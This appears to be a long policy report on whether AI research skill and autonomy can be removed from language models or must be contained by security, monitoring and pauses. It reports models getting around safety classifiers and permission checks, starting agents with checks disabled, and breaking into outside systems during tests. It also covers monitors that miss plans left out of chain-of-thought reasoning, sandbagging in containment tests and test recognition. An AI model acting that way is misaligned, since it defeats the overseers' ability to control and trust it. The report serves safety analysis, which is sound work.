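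Two skills can evidently be separated even when they share neurons. But the exercises are short, and a model could fail all of them because it no longer produces runnable Python. The mathematics score is also a favourable measure of side effects, since the researchers trained the model to preserve that skill. To remove AI research skill, a developer would have to protect many more abilities. Fine-tuning might also restore the coding skill, as it restored biological knowledge after unlearning.

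Li and colleagues tried a different approach with Llama-3-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model. They recorded the model's internal activity in each layer as it read problems of one type, and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each value. These define a box around the usual activity for that skill:

μ ± ασ

The number α sets the size of the box. If the activity for a new question falls inside the box, the system stops the model and replies that the query is not valid. In the last layer, a box large enough to hold every mathematics question still contained no coding questions. In most tests, the method lowered performance by more than 80% on the chosen skill and by less than 10% elsewhere.

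They call this unlearning, but it is a control, since the weights don't change and anyone who has them can run the model without the box. The experiment shows that a developer can tell coding requests from mathematics requests, which is much easier than separating the skills themselves. It would be harder to tell AI research requests from other programming requests, because a request to fix a slow data-loading script looks much the same whether the script feeds a language model or a weather forecast.

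Removing even a single program from a model can affect others. *UNBIND* (2026) covers models that reproduce code they have memorised, which the code's owner may not want. Suppressing a pattern that controls the order of steps in one program may interfere with others that use it. Several of the methods tested in the paper stopped a model from reproducing the chosen code but also made it substantially worse at unrelated programming tasks. A developer that checked only whether the code was gone would have mistaken this general damage for successful removal. The paper's own method adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is also a control.

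The side effects can also reach beyond programming. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) used unlearning to erase one type of training data at a time and see what else changed. A model that had unlearned the programming language C scored 1.59 on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 29.69 for one that had unlearned economics and 24.68 for one that had unlearned computer science. All three scored about 74 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. ReCoRD scores may be unusually fragile, since unlearning books reduced the score to 0.03, but a developer could hardly have predicted which of the two scores would fall.

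Research on unlearning has recently turned to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, but mostly for purposes other than removing skills. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) examines how to remove designated data while preserving the agent's authorised use of tools. The data may survive in the agent's stored memory even after the developer has removed it from the weights. An agent's notes on its work could similarly preserve a method that its weights no longer contained. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, includes studies of learned tool use, which is closer to a skill. It concludes that the results so far hold only for specific configurations, and that removal across several independent agents remains unsolved.

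No known experiment has removed a model's ability to work autonomously on long tasks or to do AI research. The closest evidence is about Python exercises and memorised programs, which are tiny parts of either ability. Such an experiment would also be hard to assess, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a model may pass a test for removal and still rebuild the ability indirectly, perhaps gradually as it continues to operate. A convincing test would have to let the model work on research problems for a long time, with tools and reading material, and measure whether it improved.

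### How much text a filter would have to remove

A filter for AI research might remove far more text than a filter for biology. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist for hazardous biology, which removed 8.42% of documents from their main training stage. They kept the amount of training the same by going over the remaining data slightly more than once. If training would have taken one pass over the full dataset and a filter removes a share s of it, the same amount of training takes 1/(1 − s) passes over the rest, or about 1.09 passes for the biology filter.

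The share of code and machine-learning text varies between datasets, and no count has been found for the dataset O'Brien and colleagues used. The 5% and 20% in the table are therefore assumptions, chosen to represent a small and a large share of a general dataset. The last row uses the mixed training run in *DeepSeekMath*, in which code made up 400 billion of 550 billion tokens. This is an extreme case because the researchers designed the mixture to improve mathematics. The comparison is approximate because the biology figure is a share of documents, while the others are shares of tokens.

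| Material removed | Share of the data | Passes over the remaining data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents flagged by the biology blocklist | 8.42% | 1.09 |
| Code and machine-learning text, small share (assumed) | 5% | 1.05 |
| Code and machine-learning text, large share (assumed) | 20% | 1.25 |
| Code in the mixed DeepSeekMath run | 73% | 3.67 |

If code makes up the small share of the data, filtering it out would remove less than the biology filter did. If it makes up the large share, training would have to repeat a quarter of the remaining data, which seems manageable. The amount of text lost is therefore a weak objection to removing code from a general dataset. A stronger objection is that other abilities depend on the same text. This problem is even worse for planning and reasoning, because there is no natural boundary around the text a filter should remove. Even with medicine, more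 aggressive filtering weakened the abilities that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep.

### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that filtering training data seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it covers broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. It also notes that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data produce a model's capabilities.

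In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that filtering an entire field of science or engineering out of the training data can produce a lasting safeguard, but filtering for simple tendencies, such as toxicity, or for niche scientific topics does not. They also note that an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective, so the result may depend on how the developer does the filtering. The two reviews do not independently confirm each other, because both rely on O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment.

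Machine learning is a broad field with its own textbooks, conferences and technical terms, so filtering the training data could probably make a model largely ignorant of it. But the model would still be able to code and reason, which may be enough for it to learn the subject from a few documents.

Autonomy fits neither side of the comparison, because it is broad but isn't a domain of knowledge. Like toxicity, it doesn't depend on any particular document, so if O'Brien and colleagues are right about why filtering works poorly on toxicity, filtering should also work poorly on autonomy. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, and give the example of hacking and defending against hackers. AI research and ordinary software engineering seem at least as closely tied.

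### Removing part of the ability

These difficulties are reasons not to try to remove all of a model's autonomy or AI research skill. A developer might still make the model less dangerous by removing a part, such as specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model might write excellent software without knowing how to design a new network architecture or stabilise a large training run. This knowledge meets several of the conditions that made biology a feasible target. Much of it depends on experiments, it appears in recognisable documents, and a developer could probably label those documents accurately. The model would become less helpful to scientists in other fields who use machine learning, but it should keep most of its other abilities.

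The main obstacle to removal is that users can supply the missing material in their prompts. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes this point, and the biology experiments confirmed it. A machine learning research agent would encounter the material in its normal work, because it has to read papers, documentation and other people's code. Removal might slow the agent down, especially on problems that require knowledge from many papers at once, but nobody has measured by how much.

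A developer's own unpublished research would be a better target for removal. It is a small body of text that the developer can identify without a classifier, and outsiders can't easily obtain it. If the developer kept it out of the training data, someone who stole the weights would not also get the research. The developer's agents could still look it up, subject to the usual access rules. Excluding this research would protect trade secrets more than it would reduce the model's general research skill, so it would mainly help against theft.

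A different proposal targets what a model knows about its own situation. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text on alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of how developers monitor a model's chain of thought and of honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that test what a model does when it thinks nobody is watching. They expect their results for medicine to extend to this material, but they haven't tested it. The model would keep its research skill and autonomy but know less about how to evade oversight, the ability that concerns Google at its stealth and situational awareness level.

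Barez and colleagues see a similar use for unlearning. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of its own situation and observe how it behaves. If the model behaved worse when it could no longer recognise a test, its earlier good behaviour would look less trustworthy. The altered copy could stay in the laboratory, so the unlearning wouldn't need to withstand an attacker's fine-tuning.

Removing this knowledge may not work for long. Filtering has done poorly on niche subjects, and descriptions of safety tests are closer to those than to a whole science. A capable model may also work out from the test itself that it is being tested. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that had passed a filter. For example, any news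 story about AI companies might give a model some idea of how they supervise their systems.

The filtered model would also be worse at safety work. Barez and colleagues argue that in cybersecurity, a model that doesn't understand vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. Similarly, a model that had never read about deceptive behaviour or monitoring might be poor at checking other models' logs. A developer could train one model without this material for research and another with it for monitoring, but would then have to maintain both.

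The remaining option is to confine a skill to a detachable part of the network, as researchers have done with virology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* comes closest to doing this for programming, with a removable module for Lisp, but a model without that module could still program in other languages. A module for AI research would have to contain the skills that distinguish research from other programming and leave general skills outside. If the general skills are enough to do much of the research, removing the module would achieve little, and moving them into the module as well would leave the public model unable to program.

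A developer that filtered the training data for its public model could still keep a complete version for trusted users, without training it from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that further training could restore the missing material fairly efficiently. For AI research, the first trusted user would probably be the developer itself, so the complete model would still be in use inside the company.

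## Who poses the danger and who needs the capability

A developer might want to leave AI research skill in its models even if it could remove the skill without weakening anything else. The person most likely to need a model's help with a biological weapon is an outsider who lacks knowledge, so withholding it hinders them. But the first and heaviest user of a model that can do AI research is the developer itself. The developer fears AI progress too fast for humans to oversee, theft of the model, and sabotage by a misaligned model working inside the company. Removing the skill from the version customers use would do little to prevent any of these harms.

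Removing the skill from the model that the developer's own staff use would reduce all three dangers but deprive the developer of a tool it badly wants. The argument for keeping the skill therefore depends on both a claim about where the danger comes from and a judgement that the benefits are worth the risk, and the companies making that judgement stand to profit from it.

### What an outsider lacks

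Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of its latest model, describes an exercise that tested how far a model can make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhD-level training worked in teams with experts in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of a fungus that attacks crops. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

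The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The biologists were all trained scientists and only had to write a plan, so this is weak evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory. But it does suggest a model can supply specialist knowledge to people who don't have it, which is the kind of help that capability removal would take away.

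Withholding knowledge is less useful against a well-funded team trying to design a new weapon, because such a team can hire biologists and read the papers. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts this team would need. The model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. A later model could overcome these weaknesses by becoming a better scientist in general, without learning anything more about viruses.

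METR found similar weaknesses when it assessed the model's AI research ability before release. Mythos 5.1 was especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success, but below expert level in the judgement that open-ended research requires. If the same improvement in judgement could bring a model closer to both the AI research threshold and the higher biological threshold, the two have more in common than the usual contrast suggests. The picture of an outsider who lacks knowledge best fits the lower biological threshold.

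### Danger from inside the company

If Google is right that no outsider will put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, its own researchers will probably be the first to use a Google model to accelerate that research to a dangerous degree. Changing the version that customers use would not stop them. Google makes its claim about outsiders when discussing how to assess its models, and doesn't mention removing capabilities. The argument doesn't apply to biology, because Google isn't trying to build weapons.

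The claim is less convincing for a small developer, because a government or larger company that obtained its model might have far more computing power and staff to use with it.

Google also expects early acceleration to come mainly from models built into a company's workflows. If so, a customer who has only the model would miss much of the benefit, so withholding the skill from customers would prevent less harm. The developer could also reduce the danger by changing the workflow rather than the weights, for example by requiring a person to approve every large training run.

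This reasoning is much weaker at Google's higher level, where anyone with the weights and enough computing power could build far more powerful models. Keeping the capability from outsiders would then matter a great deal.

Changing the public product would help least against a misaligned model used internally. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These incidents fall far short of sabotage. They made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

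### Developers' plans for automated research

Developers are building this ability deliberately. The Information describes an automated AI researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of creating one by March 2028. Fortune (2026) says it could set its own research questions. OpenAI also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

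OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output.

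Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put none at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

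In an assessment published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index of test results. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reported on the assessment in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* ("Anthropic almost doubles the speed at which it develops its models").

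These figures give a rough estimate of how much Anthropic would slow down without AI help. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without that 0.72, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times the earlier pace, nearly 40% slower than now. METR considers the 80% figure highly uncertain and notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the models' real improvement.

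METR's central estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's AI research threshold, although Anthropic's test has other conditions. On 1 September, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, because the company saw no sustained doubling caused by AI and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promised a report on where the company now stands.

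OpenAI wants automated research partly because it expects the work to make advanced AI cheaper. It also argues that an automated AI researcher could do safety research, helping to solve alignment and build defences against dangerous agents. If so, removing the capability would slow safety work as well as other AI research. OpenAI adds that these benefits don't necessarily make rapid self-improvement desirable. It does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

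### Whether the motive is commercial

A company that profits from automated research has an interest in deciding that controls are enough. It also judges for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His accusation doesn't establish the companies' motives, but the conflict of interest exists regardless.

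Anthropic's use of computing power offers a rough check on the claim that automated research serves safety. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. On these figures, AI-run research leaned more towards safety than the company's research as a whole, but safety was still a small part of it. A single week is limited evidence, and computing power is a poor measure of how much safety work achieves.

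Commercial and protective motives can also lead to the same decision. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and McCandlish said it withheld the causes of the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted from the redactions. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Diario Popular, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

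A commercial motive would not make the claim about the source of the danger wrong, because removing research skill from a public model would leave the company's internal research untouched whatever the company's motive. The motive matters much more to the judgement that the benefits of internal use are greater than the risks, because outsiders can't easily check the benefits or the risks. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators, with access comparable to its employees', could help with checking both.

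The value of AI research can't by itself explain the difference in treatment, because biology research is valuable too. Anthropic reported when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the models were proposing new hypotheses in the life sciences. The crop disease exercise was also defensive, and most of its participants thought they could not have managed without the model.

Removing biological knowledge and removing AI research skill would hurt different groups. If a developer removed advanced biology from its models, universities and drug companies would lose most of the benefit and the developer would lose some sales. If it removed AI research skill from every model, it would lose its own research assistants. A developer might therefore be more willing to remove biological knowledge, but that gives no one else a reason to prefer that choice. A better reason for removing biological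 knowledge is that dangerous biology is a small part of useful biology, so most scientists could still benefit from a filtered model.

### Cybersecurity as a hard case

In cybersecurity, as in biology, much of the danger comes from outsiders such as criminals or foreign governments. But hacking skill overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. If the threat from outsiders alone justified removing a capability, developers would have a strong reason to remove hacking skill from their public models.

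Anthropic has instead released one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted can access Mythos 5.1 directly. In Fable 5.1, a small detector checks the model's internal activity and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. If the exchange is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

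The public version is much worse at hacking as a result. With its safeguards off, the model wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of Firefox running without some of its usual defences. The classifiers consistently blocked tests of this kind, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8. As long as the safeguards hold, an ordinary customer gets much the same result as if the developer had removed the skill, while a vetted defender can still use it.

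Anthropic also decides what to block partly by who is likely to ask. Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. The classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form most users receive, because attackers do this more often. Anthropic accepts that this will also block some harmless work.

OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It restricts Astra's cybersecurity features in a similar way. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI could not rule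 out that Astra had reached this level, but still argued that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

Google recognises that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it recommends only security level 2+ for such a model. Its reason is that automated defences and changes in how society protects itself could limit the damage after a theft. Google is less hopeful about some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats because defences against them are hard to build. Defenders' ability to use the same skill to undo the harm therefore matters as much as who the attackers are.

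The cyber case suggests that when the threat comes from outsiders, developers screen their users, and consider removing a capability only where screening fails or the lost knowledge has little legitimate use. Anthropic takes the same approach to biology, relaxing Mythos 5.1's biological safeguards for life scientists it has verified.

Anthropic could in principle restrict AI research by the same method. According to The Hacker News (2026), the earlier Fable 5 redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). That list does not include AI research in general. Anthropic's policy does not yet call for such a restriction, because the company judged its models to be below the threshold. If Anthropic introduced one, its own researchers would presumably keep full access as the most trusted users.

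Sorting customers doesn't address every danger in cybersecurity either. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal customer involved. For Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its use as an agent, including in training. A model doing AI research would need the same kind of internal controls.

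### A public model without the skill

The most natural compromise is for a developer to keep the AI research skill for itself and sell a model without it. Suppose the developer trains one model that can do all of a research team's work and keeps it inside the company. It also trains a public model that cannot do AI research but is equally good at everything else, including ordinary programming, and nobody can restore the missing skill. These assumptions are generous, given how closely AI research and ordinary programming overlap. The table compares this arrangement with offering a single model that blocks AI research requests from the public, and with giving up the skill altogether.

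| Harm | Would two models prevent it? | Would one model with blocked requests prevent it? | Would giving up the skill prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer uses the product to speed up dangerous AI research | Yes | Yes, unless the customer gets past the block | Yes |
| A thief uses stolen weights for AI research | Only if the thief takes the public model | No | Yes |
| The developer's own research outruns its oversight | No | No | Yes, as far as AI is the cause |
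| A misaligned model sabotages research inside the company | No | No | In part, since the model would do less of the research |
| A competitor automates research with its own model | No | No | No |

Having separate public and complete models would help most against theft. When one set of weights serves everyone, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the servers that answer ordinary customers hold a model with all the dangerous abilities. A developer with two models could keep the complete one on fewer servers and give fewer people access to it, so someone who broke into the customer servers would find only the public model. The complete model would still need very strong security, since a capable thief would know to target it.

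The two-model plan would not slow the developer down. Its agents could still design experiments and train their successors, and a misaligned agent would have the same access to the company's code. This would matter little if customers' misuse were the main danger. But when a model can automate research, the developer's own use is at least as worrying, and under this plan only internal controls would limit that use.

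The plan could also worsen the danger of sudden shifts in the global balance of power, which Anthropic's threshold covers, because the developer would keep a research tool that everyone else, including academics and independent safety researchers, would lose. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* quotes Anthropic's call to minimise "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Having two models would add a gap between what labs and the public can do. The developer could let vetted outsiders use the complete model, as it does for defenders in cybersecurity, but every new user would add some risk of misuse or theft.

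Part of this gap already exists, since Anthropic refers to two internal models that it has no plans to release publicly. Changing the public models' abilities would not affect any danger from using these two inside the company.

Removing the skill altogether would protect against more of these harms, but a developer would have to remove it from every model its staff could use. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI thinks researchers partly switched to models that the new rules didn't cover. These figures measure computing power rather than research results, but they suggest that removing the skill from only the newest model would send much of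 the work to older ones. Competitors could also keep using their own models that have the skill.

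## Whether the controls are strong enough to stand alone

A developer that leaves autonomy and AI research skill in its models relies heavily on its controls. These could fail if someone steals or publishes the weights, or if a model acts against its developer's wishes. Models did this in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The controls also have to be in place before a model reaches a threshold, so the developer must be able to tell when a model is getting close.

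### Stolen weights

Anthropic and Google recommend that the industry use roughly SL4 security for models that can automate AI research, but none of the three companies has promised to reach that level before it has such a model. Google may settle for whatever security other developers apply.

Anthropic says that it could implement its current biological safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but that the measures for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations. Its Risk Reports will describe any gap between the two, but Anthropic has no deadline for closing it.

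Tying security to what the rest of the field does makes some sense. If five companies have similar models and four of them reach SL4, a foreign intelligence service can still steal the capability from the fifth. The argument doesn't work for a company with a clear lead, because a thief could get the capability only from that company. Good security is most valuable in that case, and competitors' weak security doesn't justify neglecting it.

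Anthropic has recently done more than its policy requires. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which chief executive Dario Amodei called representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Those flaws existed while Anthropic was already training frontier models, and the total doesn't show how serious they were or how many others remain.

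Attackers are also getting better tools. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model, which is for vetted security researchers, helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. In 2024, RAND graded its security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand. A criminal group with a model like this might manage an attack that only a state could have carried out then, so a company could fall behind attackers without weakening its security.

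Others can also copy some of the capability without stealing the weights. According to CNA, OpenAI reports more attempts to distil its models. Protecting the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because it relies on answers the model gives in normal use. The developer has to detect the attempt or withhold the answers. Removing a skill from the public model would help, since nobody can distil an ability the model lacks.

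Removal would help much less against the thieves SL4 is meant to stop. An attacker who already had suitable text could undo the biology filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with about $50 of computing time. A state that can rob a well-defended company can afford far more, although restoring research skill in a frontier model would also cost much more than $50. Removal would protect better against people who later receive a leaked copy and can't retrain it.

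If a developer halts development after a model has become dangerous, the weights are still on its servers and still worth stealing. Anthropic's postponement was better timed because the company can finish strengthening its security before there is a new model to steal.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer rely on internal measures such as code review and limits on network access, or on its classifiers and account checks. It also can't withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it. A published model with strong autonomy could therefore run on hardware that nobody monitors, which is partly why autonomous replication is dangerous.

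The frameworks don't rule out publishing model weights. OpenAI would reassess the model first, and Google could in principle publish even a model at its AI research levels. Anthropic's security recommendation is a reason not to publish a model past the AI research threshold, since protecting its weights from state-backed thieves would make little sense if the company then gave them away.

The companies with the strictest controls also can't stop others from publishing similar models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that other companies have released open-weight models whose cyber capabilities OpenAI described as only a few months behind the frontier. Amodei puts the overall gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If AI research ability spread at a similar rate, OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls would keep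 it scarce for about a year at most.

The ability to automate AI research might spread more slowly, because using it takes a lot of computing power for experiments, and many people who download a model won't have enough. Companies that publish weights might also stop publishing them before their models reach this level. But a delay is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare.

OpenAI thinks wider access to capable models could favour defenders in cybersecurity, because it makes flaws faster and easier to find and fix. That argument is weaker for AI research, because AI progress that outruns human oversight has no remedy comparable to repairing a software flaw before criminals exploit it.

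Removing a capability would be most useful for a model whose weights are published, since removal is one of the few safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded. For biological knowledge, it may be worth the modest loss of general ability, even though a determined user can reverse it. For AI research, no one has shown how to do it without also removing much of the model's programming skill. Outside users lose much less if the weights stay private, because they can still use the model through the developer's servers. Halting would work only if every developer able to publish such a model also stopped.

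### The incidents of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access that the company's network isolation should have blocked, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals that a model got out of control").

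California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the figure of 80 depends on what California counts as an incident.

The table lists the main pauses, based on accounts from OpenAI, IT之家 and Mathur.

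| When | Reason | What the developer stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each type of work met new security requirements |
| July and August | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
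| August | The incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold when OpenAI reported on it on 18 August |
| From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter requirements | Until OpenAI had moved it to more secure systems |
| 20 September | A model in training obtained internet access | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days |
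| November | Higher security and safety standards; no incident, according to Amodei | The start of pretraining for Anthropic's next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI attributes the July incident mainly to not having applied its controls widely enough. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's belief, "based on retrospective testing", that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident.

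If that is right, OpenAI already had strong enough controls and only needed to use them in more places. But OpenAI was testing its safeguards against an attack it already understood, which is easier than stopping a new one. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Wider monitoring wouldn't help with that unless staff acted on the warnings. The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced stronger network isolation, so the first round of improvements was not enough.

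OpenAI has since built a "Control Room", which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. Deciding to use it takes much longer. If OpenAI used all the time it allows for raising an alert and ruling out a false alarm, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the monitoring system first detected a possible problem.

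Removing the agents' hacking skill would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would also have made the test pointless and taken a useful tool from defenders. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Removing specialist knowledge of machine learning would have made no obvious difference to the attack. Removing autonomy might have prevented it, since the agents acted without anyone directing each step, but no one knows how to remove autonomy and keep agents useful for long tasks.

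A halt before the test would also have prevented the incident, if it had lasted until OpenAI extended its monitoring. But OpenAI would have had to realise that it needed a halt, and at the time it thought the greatest risks lay elsewhere.

### How far developers can rely on monitoring

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely solely on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computer environment). It also says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore relies heavily on both isolation and monitoring during training, and relies more on alignment and other safeguards once staff start using a model for practical work.

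This is awkward for automated AI research, which needs a model that can work with the company's real code and systems. Staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI can isolate these models less strictly than models in training, and has to trust their alignment more.

OpenAI's monitors for Astra read the model's chain of thought and can trigger a security review that interrupts risky activity. But they work best when the model writes down what it intends to do, and a plan to cheat is much harder to catch if the model leaves it out of its reasoning.

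OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"). Monitoring could therefore get worse as the company comes to need it more. Data filtering has shown the opposite trend in small models, where the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. But those experiments covered medicine, proteins and hazardous science, and nobody has tried the same with autonomy.

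OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that should be off limits to them. This should uncover flaws that people would miss. The tests are less reassuring if a model might deliberately do the job badly, because that would make the containment appear stronger than it is.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* grades the company's confidence in different parts of its argument about misaligned models. "Pervasive" misalignment is present across a model's behaviour, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in certain situations.

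| Claim in Anthropic's report | Anthropic's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | Very unlikely |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

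Anthropic has only moderate confidence that its controls would work in the worst case, where a model is severely misaligned. Its overall finding that the risk is low therefore depends heavily on its judgement that such a model probably doesn't exist. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain the harm. The chance that the model is severely misaligned and the safeguards fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If Anthropic knew that the model was severely misaligned, the chance that the safeguards would fail would be 40%.

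The first claim in the table is an argument from inability that will probably weaken as models improve. Anthropic says its models may already have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that these abilities or the models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Models may also recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

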